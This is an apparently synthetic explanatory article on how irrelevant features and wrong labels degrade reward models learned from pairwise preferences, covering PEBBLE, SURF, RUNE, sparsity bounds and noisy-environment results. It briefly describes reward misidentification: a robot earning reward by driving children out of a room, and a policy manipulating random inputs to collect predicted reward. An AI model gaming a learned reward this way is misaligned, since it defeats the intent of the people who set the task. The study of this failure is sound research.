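# How irrelevant observation features and wrong labels degrade reward models learned from pairwise preferences

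## How a reward model is learned from pairwise preferences

Preference-based reinforcement learning trains an agent for a task whose reward nobody can write down. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent receives a number called the reward after every action and learns a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that collects as much reward as possible. In preference-based learning, a teacher instead picks the better of two short clips of the agent's behaviour. The learner fits a neural network, the reward model, to many such choices, and the agent then maximizes the network's output in place of a true reward.

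*Boosting Robustness in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Sparsity* (Muslimani, Grooten et al., 2025) gives the example of a household robot learning to clean a toy room from a person's comparisons of clips. The robot senses where the toys are, but also the sounds of children playing, the colours of the toys and the temperature of the room. For each comparison, the person says only which clip is better, not which sensor readings made it better. The reward model takes in all the readings, so it has to learn which ones matter from the pattern of answers alone. The person will also get some answers wrong and has limited time to give them.

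### The learning loop

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) scaled the method up to deep neural networks, and most later work keeps its loop with small changes. One iteration of the loop, in the form now common for simulated robots, goes as follows.

1. The agent acts. At each time step it receives an observation, which for a simulated robot is a list of numbers such as joint angles and speeds, and chooses an action. The learner stores the step together with the reward that the current reward model predicts for it.
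2. The learner cuts pairs of segments out of the stored behaviour. A segment is a short stretch of consecutive steps, often 50. The learner can draw pairs at random or look for pairs about which the reward model is unsure.
3. The teacher labels each pair: the first segment is better, the second is better, or the two are equally good. If the teacher cannot compare them, the learner throws the pair away.
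4. The learner fits the reward model to all the labels it has so far.
5. The new reward model rescores the stored experience, because the rewards saved in step 1 came from an older model.
6. The agent updates its policy to earn more predicted reward, and goes back to acting.

Labeling has to continue throughout training because an improving agent reaches situations that the early clips did not contain, and the early labels provide little information about them. When Christiano and colleagues collected all comparisons at the start of training, the reward model captured only part of the true reward. In the video game Pong, some agents trained this way avoided losing points but never tried to score, and kept up the same volley indefinitely.

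The comparison budget is the total number of comparisons the learner may request. In the 2017 experiments, the hired labellers took 3 to 5 seconds on an average pair, and a task needed 30 minutes to 5 hours of human time. Budgets in simulated robot control vary with the task. In their main experiments, Muslimani and colleagues allowed 400 comparisons for swinging up a pole on a cart and 10,000 for getting a humanoid body to stand. At 3 to 5 seconds each, 10,000 comparisons would take one person 8 to 14 hours.

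### From comparisons to a reward

The labels are choices, and the agent needs numbers. The link between them is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Write $\sigma^0$ and $\sigma^1$ for the two segments and $\hat r(s_t, a_t)$ for the reward that the model predicts at step $t$, given observation $s_t$ and action $a_t$. The predicted probability that the teacher prefers $\sigma^1$ is

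$$P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^0] = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat r(s_t^1, a_t^1)}{\exp \sum_t \hat r(s_t^0, a_t^0) + \exp \sum_t \hat r(s_t^1, a_t^1)}.$$

The predicted preference depends only on the difference between the two sums. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other.

Let $y$ be 1 if the teacher preferred $\sigma^1$, 0 if the teacher preferred $\sigma^0$, and 0.5 for a tie. The learner adjusts the network to make the cross-entropy loss small, averaged over all labelled pairs:

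$$L = -y \log P - (1-y) \log (1-P),$$

where $P$ is short for the predicted probability that the teacher prefers $\sigma^1$.

A small example shows what one label does. Take segments of three steps. For $\sigma^1$ the reward model predicts 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, which sum to 1.0. For $\sigma^0$ it predicts 0.1, −0.2 and 0.1, which sum to 0. Then

$$P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^0] = \frac{e^{1}}{e^{0} + e^{1}} = \frac{2.718}{3.718} \approx 0.731.$$

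If the teacher also prefers $\sigma^1$, the loss is −log 0.731, about 0.31. If the teacher prefers $\sigma^0$, it is −log 0.269, about 1.31. The derivative of the loss with respect to each predicted reward in $\sigma^1$ is $P - y$, so an agreeing label pushes all three predictions in $\sigma^1$ up with a strength of 0.269, and a disagreeing label pushes them down with a strength of 0.731. When the model is right and the teacher is wrong, the wrong label therefore pushes 2.7 times as hard as the correct one would have. The push is the same for all three steps because the label concerns only the sum of their rewards. The label doesn't identify which step made the segment good, or which sensor reading in that step.

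Comparisons don't determine the zero point of the reward, because adding 5 to every prediction changes no probability. Christiano and colleagues therefore rescaled the predictions to zero mean and a fixed spread. Later implementations keep each prediction between −1 and 1 with a tanh function at the network's output. Even within that range, small differences per step can produce extreme probabilities. An average advantage of 0.1 per step adds up to 5 over 50 steps, which gives a preference probability of 0.993.

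That confidence is a problem when people do the labelling, because they sometimes hit the wrong key even when the answer is obvious. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that a person answers at random 10% of the time. The predicted probability becomes $0.9P + 0.05$, which stays between 0.05 and 0.95, so a single obviously wrong label adds much less to the loss.

### PEBBLE, SURF and RUNE

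The 2017 system used reinforcement learning algorithms that learn from fresh experience and then discard it. They can cope with a reward that keeps changing, but they need a great deal of experience. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) replaced them with soft actor-critic (SAC), which stores past steps in a replay buffer and trains on them repeatedly. SAC has a critic network, which estimates the total future reward that follows an action, and an actor network, which learns to choose actions the critic rates highly while staying somewhat random. Reusing past steps reduces the experience SAC needs, but the stored rewards become outdated when the reward model changes, so PEBBLE rescores the whole buffer after every update of the reward model. On a four-legged walking task with 1,400 comparisons, rescoring markedly improved performance.

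PEBBLE also begins without the teacher, because an untrained agent only twitches and a person comparing two clips of twitching can teach it very little. For the first 10,000 steps, PEBBLE rewards the agent for novelty. The reward for a state is the logarithm of its distance to its *k*-th nearest neighbour among the states already in the buffer. PEBBLE computes this distance from every number in the observation, including any that are irrelevant to the task. When the teacher starts giving preferences, the buffer holds behaviour varied enough to be worth comparing.

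The reward model in PEBBLE is an ensemble of three networks with different random starting weights, each with three layers of 256 units. The agent receives the average of their predictions. Where the networks disagree, the labels collected so far do not determine the reward, and the learner can use the disagreement to choose the next pairs to label. Lee and colleagues mostly used a related rule that picks pairs whose predicted preference is close to 50-50. Both rules beat random choice on the quadruped task and made no difference on simpler ones.

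On the locomotion tasks of the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard set of simulated bodies that have to walk, run or balance, PEBBLE collects labels every 20,000 steps, or about 20 episodes. On the two-legged walker, the teacher labels 140 pairs per session, which uses up a budget of 1,400 in ten sessions. With that many comparisons, PEBBLE matched SAC trained on the true reward in all three locomotion tasks that Lee and colleagues tried. Their teacher made no mistakes, and they added no irrelevant inputs.

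Two extensions of PEBBLE recur as points of comparison, and both aim to get more out of each label. *SURF* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2022) uses the reward model to label more pairs when the model is at least 99% confident, and trains the model on randomly cropped segments. *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Liang, Shu and colleagues, 2022) introduced RUNE, which gives the agent a bonus for visiting states on which the reward networks disagree and shrinks that bonus over time.

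### Irrelevant features and wrong labels

A feature is one number in the observation. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) uses a causal diagram to relate features to preference labels. The true reward $r(x)$ depends on some features, $x$, but not on the others, $z$. The reward model receives both and learns a function $\hat r(x, z)$. The teacher's biases and mistakes, $\eta$, affect only the label.

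The features in $x$ are relevant; in the toy room they would include the positions of the toys. The features in $z$ are irrelevant, and they are of two kinds, which cause different problems. An independent irrelevant feature has no statistical connection with the true reward or with what the agent does. The room temperature, which drifts with the weather, is nearly independent, as are the random numbers that Muslimani and colleagues append to the observations in control tasks. A correlated irrelevant feature varies with the true reward in the training comparisons but doesn't cause it. Suppose the children tend to wander off as the floor clears. The tidier clip is then usually the quieter one, and a reward model that scores only silence will predict most of the labels correctly. A robot trained on that model could get a high reward from it by driving the children out.

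A label error is a preference label that contradicts the true reward. It belongs to $\eta$ and does not depend on what the robot senses. A robot that observes only relevant features can still receive wrong labels, and the temperature reading remains in the observations even if the teacher makes no errors.

The literature calls both irrelevant features and wrong labels "noise", which makes titles and abstracts easy to misread. Muslimani and colleagues call their method R2N, for "Robust-to-Noise", where noise means irrelevant features; they leave uncertain or mistaken feedback out of scope. *RIME* (2024) also aims for robustness to "noisy preferences", meaning wrong labels. Tien and colleagues also use the word for random actions that they mix into an expert's behaviour to get a varied set of clips.

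### Simulated teachers

In most of these experiments, a program labels the pairs instead of a person. It adds up the task's true reward, which the agent never sees, over each segment and compares the totals to produce the label. This simulated teacher answers instantly and costs nothing, so researchers can repeat a training run five or ten times and vary one setting at a time. They can also score the trained agent on the same reward that produced the labels, which they couldn't do with a human teacher because nobody can look up a person's true reward function.

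To compare simulated teachers with people, Christiano and colleagues trained the same simulated robots on labels from each. Human labels ranged from half as useful as simulated ones to equally useful, except on one task where they were more useful, apparently because the instructions told people to favour a robot that stayed upright. In Atari games, training on human labels often worked about as well as training on 40% fewer simulated labels. These ratios are rough because each human result came from a single run, but they suggest that tests with a perfect simulated teacher somewhat overstate how well the method works with people.

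Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, built imperfect teachers to narrow this gap. A 2024 survey, *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024), credits B-Pref as the first benchmark to test such algorithms consistently without costly human feedback. Its teachers share one formula, the Bradley-Terry probability again, now with the true reward $r$ and two extra dials:

$$P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^0; \beta, \gamma] = \frac{\exp\big(\beta \sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{H-t} r(s_t^1, a_t^1)\big)}{\exp\big(\beta \sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{H-t} r(s_t^0, a_t^0)\big) + \exp\big(\beta \sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{H-t} r(s_t^1, a_t^1)\big)}.$$

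$H$ is the segment length. The constant $\beta$ sets how consistently the teacher picks the better segment. At $\beta = 0$ the teacher picks at random, and as $\beta$ approaches infinity it always picks the better segment. The factor $\gamma$ is at most 1, and lower values give earlier steps less weight. Before drawing a preference from the formula, the program checks two thresholds, one for refusing to answer and one for declaring a tie. After drawing a preference, it flips it with probability $\epsilon$. The perfect teacher has infinite $\beta$, $\gamma = 1$, $\epsilon = 0$ and both thresholds at zero. Each imperfect teacher changes one of these settings.

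| Teacher | Changed setting | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Stochastic | $\beta = 1$ | Often picks the worse segment when the two are close, rarely when they are far apart |
| Mistaken | $\epsilon = 0.1$ | Returns the wrong label for 10% of pairs, however clear the difference |
| Short-sighted | $\gamma = 0.9$ | Judges mainly by the end of each segment |
| Skipping | skip threshold above 0 | Gives no label when both segments earn too little |
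| Indifferent | tie threshold above 0 | Returns a tie when the two sums are close |

The stochastic teacher errs more often when the two segments' true sums are close. It picks the worse segment 27% of the time if the sums differ by 1, and 0.7% of the time if they differ by 5. The mistaken teacher picks the worse segment 10% of the time in both cases. Of the two, only the stochastic teacher chooses segments with the probabilities assumed in the reward model's loss function.

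When the short-sighted teacher compares 50-step segments, the last ten steps carry about 65% of the total weight, and the first step carries less than 1% as much weight as the last. The teacher can therefore prefer a segment that starts badly and ends well to one with a higher total reward.

Both thresholds equal a tenth of what an average segment currently earns, so they change with the agent's progress. If the agent earns 600 in an episode of 1,000 steps, an average 50-step segment earns 30, and the indifferent teacher declares a tie whenever two segments' total rewards differ by less than 3. Neither this teacher nor the skipping one ever labels the worse segment as better. The teachers that often led to poor performance in B-Pref's tests were the stochastic and mistaken ones. Lee and colleagues kept the flaws separate to isolate each one's effect, and they acknowledge that perhaps no single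 flaw matches how people actually answer.

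## Why irrelevant features use up comparisons

Random numbers in the observation slow learning down even if the teacher never makes a mistake. The cause is easiest to see in a linear reward model, which has one weight $w_j$ for each feature $x_j$ and adds up the weighted features at every step. A segment's predicted reward then depends only on its total of each feature. Let $\Delta_j$ be the total of feature $j$ over $\sigma^1$ minus its total over $\sigma^0$, and let $d$ be the number of features. The Bradley-Terry probability becomes

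$$P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^0] = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\big(-\sum_{j=1}^{d} w_j \Delta_j\big)}.$$

Preference learning with a linear reward is logistic regression, a standard statistical model for outcomes with two possible values, so theorems about logistic regression apply to it.

The learner has to set $d$ weights from $n$ labels. Leaving ties aside, a label carries at most one bit of information, however long the two segments are. In a thousand comparisons of 50-step segments, the teacher sees 100,000 time steps but provides at most 1,000 bits. Each irrelevant feature adds another weight that the learner must set from the same labels.

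### How a random number gets a weight

In Cheetah-run, a simulated two-legged cheetah has to run fast. The task has 17 features, and Muslimani and colleagues added 154 random numbers, for a total of 171. Each random number comes from a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1) and changes at every step.

Suppose one of these random numbers adds up to 9 over the segment the teacher prefers and to −3 over the other, so its $\Delta$ is 12. If the reward model was undecided, with $P = 0.5$, the label pushes the random number's weight up with a strength of 0.5 × 12 = 6. A relevant feature with a $\Delta$ of 12 would get the same push, so only more comparisons can separate the two. In the next pair, the random number is as likely to be higher in the losing segment as in the winning one, so its pushes partly cancel, while those on a relevant feature mostly point the same way. Over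 $n$ comparisons, the total push on the relevant feature grows in proportion to $n$, while the total push on the random number grows in proportion to $\sqrt n$.

The leftover imbalance is still large at the number of comparisons used in practice. Over 1,000 comparisons, a random feature will be higher in the preferred segment about 500 times, give or take 16. With 154 random features, the most extreme one will typically agree or disagree with the teacher about 545 times. A relevant feature with a small true weight could easily produce the same count. Over 100 comparisons, the most extreme random feature will agree or disagree about 64 times.

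Minimizing the loss gives irrelevant features nonzero weights because it fits these chance patterns. At the minimum, the comparisons' contributions to the gradient for each weight sum to zero. For an irrelevant feature, this happens at a weight of zero only if the feature is uncorrelated with the reward model's remaining errors, which practically never occurs in a finite sample.

### How small wrong weights add up

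Each wrong weight is small, but there are 154 of them and their effects add up. Suppose they all have the same size $w$. The total of a standard normal feature over 50 steps has a variance of 50, so the difference between two segments has a variance of 100. Together, 154 independent features add a variance of $15{,}400\,w^2$ to the score difference, which is a standard deviation of about $124\,w$. A weight of 0.01 therefore typically shifts the score difference by 1.24, which moves the predicted preference for two equally good segments from 50% to 78%.

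How large $w$ will be depends on the number of comparisons. For a teacher who chooses with Bradley-Terry probabilities, the usual large-sample formula for logistic regression gives each irrelevant weight an error variance of at least $1/(n \times \tfrac14 \times 100)$. The 100 is the variance of $\Delta$, and the ¼ is the largest possible value of $P(1-P)$. With 1,000 comparisons, the typical weight is therefore at least 0.0063, and the irrelevant features together shift the score difference by about 0.78. The square of that shift is

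$$\frac{154 \times 100}{1{,}000 \times 25} = 4 \times \frac{154}{1{,}000}.$$

The squared error does not depend on the segment length. Apart from the factor of 4, it is the number of irrelevant features divided by the number of comparisons.

In a linear model, this error hurts the agent less than it hurts the predictions. The random numbers average zero and no action changes them, so their weights add nothing to the expected reward of any policy. The weights do add noise to the reward at each step, which the critic has to average out. In this example the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.08, nearly as large as a real advantage of 0.1 per step. The wrong weights can also waste comparisons directly, because the random numbers may offset a clear difference in true reward and move the predicted preference close to 50-50, the range from which PEBBLE picks its questions.

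### Error rates with and without sparsity

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) proved a general version of this result in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*. They measured a reward model's error as the squared gap between the predicted and true score differences, averaged over the compared pairs. When the learner fits a linear reward by minimizing the cross-entropy loss, this error is at most of order $d/n$. The bound holds for comparisons of single actions and of whole trajectories. Without further assumptions, no method can guarantee an error of smaller order for every true reward.

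Learning takes fewer comparisons if the true weights are sparse, meaning that only $k$ of the $d$ weights are nonzero. Yao, He and Gastpar (2025) showed in *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning* that the best possible rate then drops to order $(k/n)\log(d/k)$. The logarithm comes from having to find out which features matter. There are about $10^{23}$ ways to choose 17 features out of 171, so identifying the right set takes 77 bits. Each comparison gives at most one bit, so even a perfect teacher would have to answer at least 77 comparisons before a learner could be sure of the set, and learning the 17 weights would take more.

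For Cheetah-run with 154 random numbers and 1,000 comparisons, $d = 171$, $k = 17$ and $n = 1{,}000$. The table omits the action inputs that the reward model also receives and the constants in front of the rates. It counts all 17 original features as relevant.

| What the learner can use | Rate | Value at 1,000 comparisons | Comparisons for a value of 0.171 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No knowledge of sparsity | $d/n$ | 0.171 | 1,000 |
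| Only 17 features matter, but not which | $(k/n)\log(d/k)$ | 0.039 | about 230 |
| The identity of the 17 features | $k/n$ | 0.017 | about 100 |

A learner that ignores sparsity needs about ten times as many comparisons as one that knows the relevant features. Most of the extra comparisons are avoidable in principle, because a learner that searches for the relevant features needs only a little over twice as many as one that knows them. The gap between ignoring sparsity and searching widens as random numbers are added. Another 171 of them would double the value for the learner that ignores sparsity to 0.342, but raise the value for the learner that searches only to 0.051.

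These rates depend on several assumptions. The features are fixed and known in advance, and the true reward is a weighted sum of them. The teacher answers with some randomness, following Bradley-Terry or a similar model. Features and weights stay within fixed limits. The error is measured only on the pairs the teacher compared, not on the situations the agent reaches later.

The omitted constants also matter. In the bound of Zhu and colleagues, the squared error contains a factor that grows steeply with the largest score difference that the limits on features and weights allow. If the product of those two limits rises from 1 to 5, the factor becomes almost 900 times larger. The rates therefore describe how the error changes with $d$, $k$ and $n$, but they don't predict its size in a particular task, and 0.171 is not a forecast of lost return.

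### Finding the relevant features with an l1 penalty

The method that Yao and colleagues used to prove that the sparse rate is attainable tries every possible set of $k$ features and keeps the best fit. With $10^{23}$ sets, no computer could run it. They therefore also analysed a practical substitute, the l1 penalty, which adds the sum of the absolute values of all weights, times a constant $\beta$, to the loss:

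$$L(w) + \beta \sum_{j=1}^{d} |w_j|.$$

The penalty pulls every weight towards zero with the same strength $\beta$, however small the weight is. A weight leaves zero only if the comparisons push it harder than $\beta$. The average push from a chance pattern shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$, and the largest of $d$ chance pushes is about $\sqrt{\log d}$ times a typical one. Setting $\beta$ in proportion to $\sqrt{\log d / n}$ therefore keeps most irrelevant weights at exactly zero while still allowing strong relevant weights to become nonzero. This choice of $\beta$ doesn't require knowing $k$. But the penalty also shrinks the relevant weights and can remove weak ones.

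Yao and colleagues proved two guarantees for this method. Under the assumptions above, the error is at most of order $\sqrt{(k/n)\log d}$. This improves to order $(k/n)\log d$, which is close to the best possible, if no small group of features nearly duplicates a combination of the others. Features that are independent random numbers meet that condition once there are enough comparisons, but correlated features may not. In the Cheetah-run example, the better rate gives 0.087. The weaker rate gives 0.30, which is higher than the value without sparsity.

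The constants are again too large for these figures to serve as guarantees at a realistic number of comparisons. When features and weights both have a limit of 1, the constant in front of the better rate is about 6,800. The bound at 1,000 comparisons is then close to 700, although the error cannot exceed 4 under the same limits. Only experiments can show whether the penalty helps in practice.

The more common l2 penalty, which adds up squared weights, doesn't give the same benefit because its pull weakens as a weight gets smaller, so weights shrink without reaching zero. *A survey and taxonomy of loss functions in machine learning* (2023) summarizes a comparison of the two penalties for logistic regression. The number of examples needed grows with the logarithm of the number of irrelevant features under l1, but at least in proportion to that number in the worst case under l2. The l2 result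 also holds for every method whose predictions would stay the same if the input space were rotated. Rotation mixes all the features together, so such a method can't use the fact that relevance belongs to individual features.

### Tests on synthetic data and language models

Yao and colleagues first tested the l1 penalty on synthetic comparisons that fit the assumptions of their theory. They used 100 features with values between 0 and 1, gave $k$ of them random weights, and generated the labels from the Bradley-Terry model. Over 20 repetitions, the penalized model had a lower average error than the unpenalized one. Its advantage was larger when fewer features mattered, and especially clear with few comparisons. Across sample sizes from 10 to 100,000, the best $\beta$ they found fell roughly as $1/\sqrt n$, matching their theory.

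They then trained reward models for language models on two datasets. The first, rm-static, contains 76,300 pairs of machine-written responses with human choices between them. The second, SHP, contains responses written by people. Each reward model is a language model whose last layer they replaced with one that outputs a single score for a written response to a prompt. In the main comparison, they trained all layers and applied the penalty only to the last. The table gives the percentage of test pairs in which the preferred response got the higher score.

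| Language model | rm-static, no penalty | rm-static, l1 penalty | SHP, no penalty | SHP, l1 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 60.5 | 61.8 | 60.8 | 62.1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 66.8 | 67.7 | 64.4 | 65.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 68.4 | 69.4 | 66.5 | 67.3 |

The gains are consistent but small, between 0.8 and 1.3 percentage points. They are partly due to selection, because Yao and colleagues tried 13 penalty strengths and reported the one with the highest average accuracy, while the unpenalized model had only one setting. The averages come from five training runs, or three for the largest model. By comparison, switching from Pythia-70M to Llama-3.2-1B raised accuracy on rm-static by 6.3 points.

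In a further experiment that fits the theory more closely, Yao and colleagues froze all of Llama-3.2-1B except the last layer, so that the reward was a weighted sum of 2,048 fixed features, and set $\beta$ to $0.5/\sqrt n$ without tuning it. The penalty improved accuracy on both datasets at every sample size they tried, and they reported a gain of 3% or more. The share of features used by the fitted model rose from about 4.5% with 800 comparisons to 7.5% with 3,200 on rm-static, and from 4.2% to 7.2% on SHP.

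This is better evidence that the penalty reduces the number of comparisons needed, because nobody chose its strength by looking at the results. It doesn't show that the penalty selected the relevant features, since we don't know which of the 2,048 are relevant. The number of features in use grew by more than half between 800 and 3,200 comparisons, which would be odd if a small, fixed set mattered and the rest were pure noise, but makes sense if many features matter slightly and a weaker penalty keeps more of them.

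### Fitting the labels without the right features

With few comparisons, training loss can't be used to detect that a reward model has learned the wrong features, because a linear model can fit the labels perfectly even when its features are all random numbers.

A set of comparisons is linearly separable if some choice of weights gives the preferred segment the higher score in every pair. Thomas Cover worked out in 1965 how often this happens by chance. For $n$ comparisons in $d$ dimensions, with labels that have nothing to do with the features, the probability is

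$$P(n, d) = 2^{1-n} \sum_{i=0}^{d-1} \binom{n-1}{i}.$$

This equals the chance of getting fewer than $d$ heads in $n-1$ tosses of a fair coin. It is exactly one half at $n = 2d$, and when $d$ is large it drops sharply around that point. If comparisons arrive one at a time, a linear model can also fit $2d$ of them on average before it first fails, as the textbook *Machine learning with neural networks* (2019) derives.

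If the cheetah's 17 real features are removed, the reward model receives only the 154 random numbers. The teacher still judges the running correctly, but the labels are unrelated to anything the reward model receives, so Cover's formula applies. With 250 comparisons, the probability that a linear reward model can fit every label is above 99.9%. With 308 it is 50%, and with 350 it is about 1%. A model that fits all 250 labels would still do no better than chance on new pairs.

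With all 171 features, the threshold for fitting arbitrary labels is 342 comparisons. Muslimani and colleagues varied the Cheetah-run budget from 100 to 10,000 comparisons, and the two smallest budgets, 100 and 200, are below this threshold. With larger budgets, the reward model still has only a few hundred labels early in training, when the agent is already learning from it. Testing on held-out comparisons would show whether the model had fitted noise, but those comparisons count toward the same budget, and accuracy measured on 100 of them has a standard error of 4 to 5 percentage points.

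Real labels depend on the relevant features, which makes a perfect fit even easier. Candès and Sur (2018), in *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate*, calculated how this dependence changes the threshold in logistic regression with normally distributed features. With random labels, the threshold is Cover's value of two comparisons per feature. It rises as the labels follow the features more closely, and in the limit of a perfectly consistent teacher, the labels are separable however many comparisons there are. Simulations with 4,000 samples closely matched the calculated threshold. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimate* (2019) extended the result to a wider family of feature distributions and to other models of binary choice. *Finite-sample performance of the maximum likelihood estimator in logistic regression* (2024) found that when the signal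 strength $B$ is large, separation remains likely until $n$ is of order $B$ times $d$.

If a simulated teacher makes no mistakes and the true reward is linear, the true weights rank every pair correctly, however many comparisons there are. Multiplying such weights by a larger number makes every correct prediction more confident, so the training loss can always approach zero and no finite set of weights fits best. Many different sets of weights rank every pair correctly, and which one the learner ends up with depends on its starting point, on limits or penalties on the weights, and on when it stops training. With fewer than about $2d$ comparisons, some of these solutions may rely little on the relevant features.

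### From linear models to neural networks

The one-bit limit applies to any reward model, so a network cannot identify 17 relevant features out of 171 with certainty from fewer than 77 comparisons either. Chance patterns also affect networks as they do linear models. In a reward model with 256 units in its first layer, as in PEBBLE, 154 random numbers add 39,424 weights, and training on the labels adjusts each of them. The separability argument is stronger for networks, because a network that can closely imitate a linear model can fit arbitrary labels wherever the linear model can, and probably with many more comparisons.

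The theorems behind these rates don't apply directly to neural networks, because they assume fixed features and a network learns its own. We also can't simply replace $d$ with the number of weights. A network with 171 inputs and three layers of 256 units has about 175,000 weights, and using that number for $d$ with 1,000 comparisons would suggest that the network could learn nothing. Networks do learn from this many comparisons, so the training procedure must favour some solutions over others. Experiments are needed to measure how strongly it favours solutions that ignore irrelevant inputs.

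An ordinary network may need many comparisons to learn to ignore irrelevant features. If its first layer starts from normally distributed random weights and is trained with plain gradient descent, rotating the input space makes no difference on average. The worst-case result for rotation-invariant methods then suggests that the number of comparisons needed grows in proportion to the number of irrelevant features. This may not hold in practice, because the worst case need not be typical and because Adam, the commonly used optimizer, breaks the rotational symmetry by adjusting each weight's step size separately.

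Unlike a linear model, a network can also mistakenly learn from chance patterns that an action is good whenever a particular random number is high. The policy observes that number too, so it can choose its actions to match and collect predicted reward without earning any true reward. As a result, the errors no longer average out over policies.

Even without neural networks, a small error on the compared pairs doesn't guarantee good behaviour. Zhu and colleagues constructed a linear problem with four actions in which the agent picks the action with the highest predicted reward. Its expected loss of true reward stays at 0.1 or more no matter how many comparisons the learner collects, because some actions are compared too rarely and the agent can choose one whose reward the model overestimates. Lowering the predicted rewards of rarely compared actions fixes this, and the loss then shrinks like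 $1/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons. Continuing to collect labels during training also helps prevent this failure. Yao and colleagues didn't train policies on their sparse reward models, so they showed improvements only in predicting preferences.

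## How much performance is lost when most features are irrelevant

With 1,000 comparisons, PEBBLE's final return in Cheetah-run falls from about 765 out of 1,000 with no added random numbers to about 238 when random numbers make up nine tenths of the observation. Muslimani and colleagues measured this drop, and similar ones in other tasks, in a type of test environment originally designed for agents that learn from the true reward.

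### The Extremely Noisy Environment

Grooten, Sokar and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic Noise Filtering with Dynamic Sparse Training in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, introduced the Extremely Noisy Environment, or ENE. It starts from any task whose observation is a list of numbers and appends standard normal random numbers, which change at every time step. Nothing tells the agent which numbers are real. The noise fraction $n_f$ is the share of the enlarged observation that consists of added numbers. If the original task has $d$ features, the enlarged one has

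$$d_{\text{ENE}} = \left\lceil \frac{d}{1 - n_f} \right\rceil .$$

The observation is twice its original size at a noise fraction of 50%, ten times at 90% and 100 times at 99%, the highest fraction that Grooten and colleagues used.

Adding random numbers to the observation doesn't change the original features, the simulated physics or the true reward. A policy that ignores the random numbers can earn as much as before, so any drop in return comes from a failure to learn, not from missing information.

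Muslimani and colleagues used a noise fraction of 90% for three tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite. This enlarged the observation from 5 to 51 numbers in Cartpole-swingup, from 17 to 171 in Cheetah-run and from 24 to 241 in Walker-walk. They used 70% for two tasks with larger observations, to keep the totals similar. Humanoid-stand went from 67 to 224. They report an increase from 68 to 260 for Quadruped-walk, but the 68 is probably a misprint for 78, since the formula gives 227 for 68 original features and 260 for 78.

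The simulated teacher in these experiments made no mistakes. It labelled pairs in 100 rounds, one every 5,000 steps, so labelling ended halfway through the million steps of training. The learner picked the pairs at random, ten per round when the budget was 1,000 comparisons. The added features were also simpler than most irrelevant features in a real room. They were unrelated to the reward, and no action could change them, whereas a robot that moves a toy changes which colours its camera records. Muslimani and colleagues propose testing human teachers and real robots with camera input next.

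### PEBBLE in Cheetah-run

The table shows PEBBLE's final return in Cheetah-run with 1,000 comparisons, averaged over five training runs, plus or minus one standard error. The counts of random numbers follow from the ENE formula.

| Noise fraction | Random numbers added | Final return | Share of noise-free return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 765 ± 15 | 100% |
| 20% | 5 | 737 ± 36 | 96% |
| 50% | 17 | 678 ± 31 | 89% |
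| 70% | 40 | 474 ± 21 | 62% |
| 90% | 154 | 238 ± 24 | 31% |
| 95% | 323 | 109 ± 17 | 14% |

When 20% of the features are random numbers, the drop in performance is smaller than the uncertainty in the averages. At 50%, the final return is 11% lower, and the area under the learning curve, which reflects returns throughout training, is 20% lower. The agent still learns to run fairly well, but it takes longer.

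The return falls fastest between 17 and 40 random numbers, by about 205 points, or 9 per added number. Between 154 and 323, it falls by less than one point per added number, partly because little return is left to lose. The return therefore doesn't follow the theoretical prediction error $d/n$ in any simple way. Doubling the number of features from 17 to 34 doubles $d/n$ but lowers the return only a little, while a further increase to 57 lowers it by more than twice as much.

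The result at 90% comes from only five runs, but Muslimani and colleagues again got an average of 238 in a separate set of 14 runs with the same settings.

Irrelevant features may also harm early training, when PEBBLE relies on its distance-based novelty reward. In the 90% setting, the 154 random numbers add about 308 to the squared distance between any two observations, give or take 35, while a difference of 1 in a real feature adds only 1. Unless the real features vary widely, the novelty reward mostly measures the random numbers and gives the agent little encouragement to try new movements. Nobody has measured how much of the loss this causes.

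### SURF and RUNE

SURF and RUNE are designed to learn from fewer comparisons, so they might help if irrelevant features hurt performance by increasing the number of comparisons needed. The next table gives final returns averaged over 14 runs.

| Task | Noise fraction | Comparisons | PEBBLE | SURF | RUNE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole-swingup | 90% | 400 | 660 | 681 | 675 |
| Walker-walk | 90% | 4,000 | 341 | 284 | 339 |
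| Cheetah-run | 90% | 1,000 | 238 | 260 | 202 |
| Quadruped-walk | 70% | 4,000 | 185 | 197 | 190 |
| Humanoid-stand | 70% | 10,000 | 6 | 5 | 6 |

Neither SURF nor RUNE reliably improves on PEBBLE. Five of their ten averages are above PEBBLE's and five are below. The largest gain, 23 points for SURF in Cheetah-run, could be due to chance. The largest difference is in Walker-walk, where SURF scored 57 points below PEBBLE, or nearly three standard errors.

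The way the two methods work suggests why. A reward model that has fitted chance patterns in the random numbers can make wrong predictions with high confidence, and SURF then trains it further on those predictions as labels. RUNE's bonus depends on disagreement between the reward networks, which can disagree about the random numbers whatever the agent does. Muslimani and colleagues did not test either explanation.

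The rows of the table aren't comparable because the tasks and budgets differ. Cartpole-swingup has only 46 random numbers, and PEBBLE still does well. Humanoid-stand has 157, almost the same number as Cheetah-run, but PEBBLE learns essentially nothing there, even with ten times as many comparisons. The task is probably responsible for part of that failure, since R2N, Muslimani and colleagues' method for pruning inputs, improved on PEBBLE in Humanoid-stand even without added noise. But R2N also reached a return of about 128 with the noise present, so 10,000 comparisons are enough to learn something about the task.

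### Irrelevant features that look like real ones

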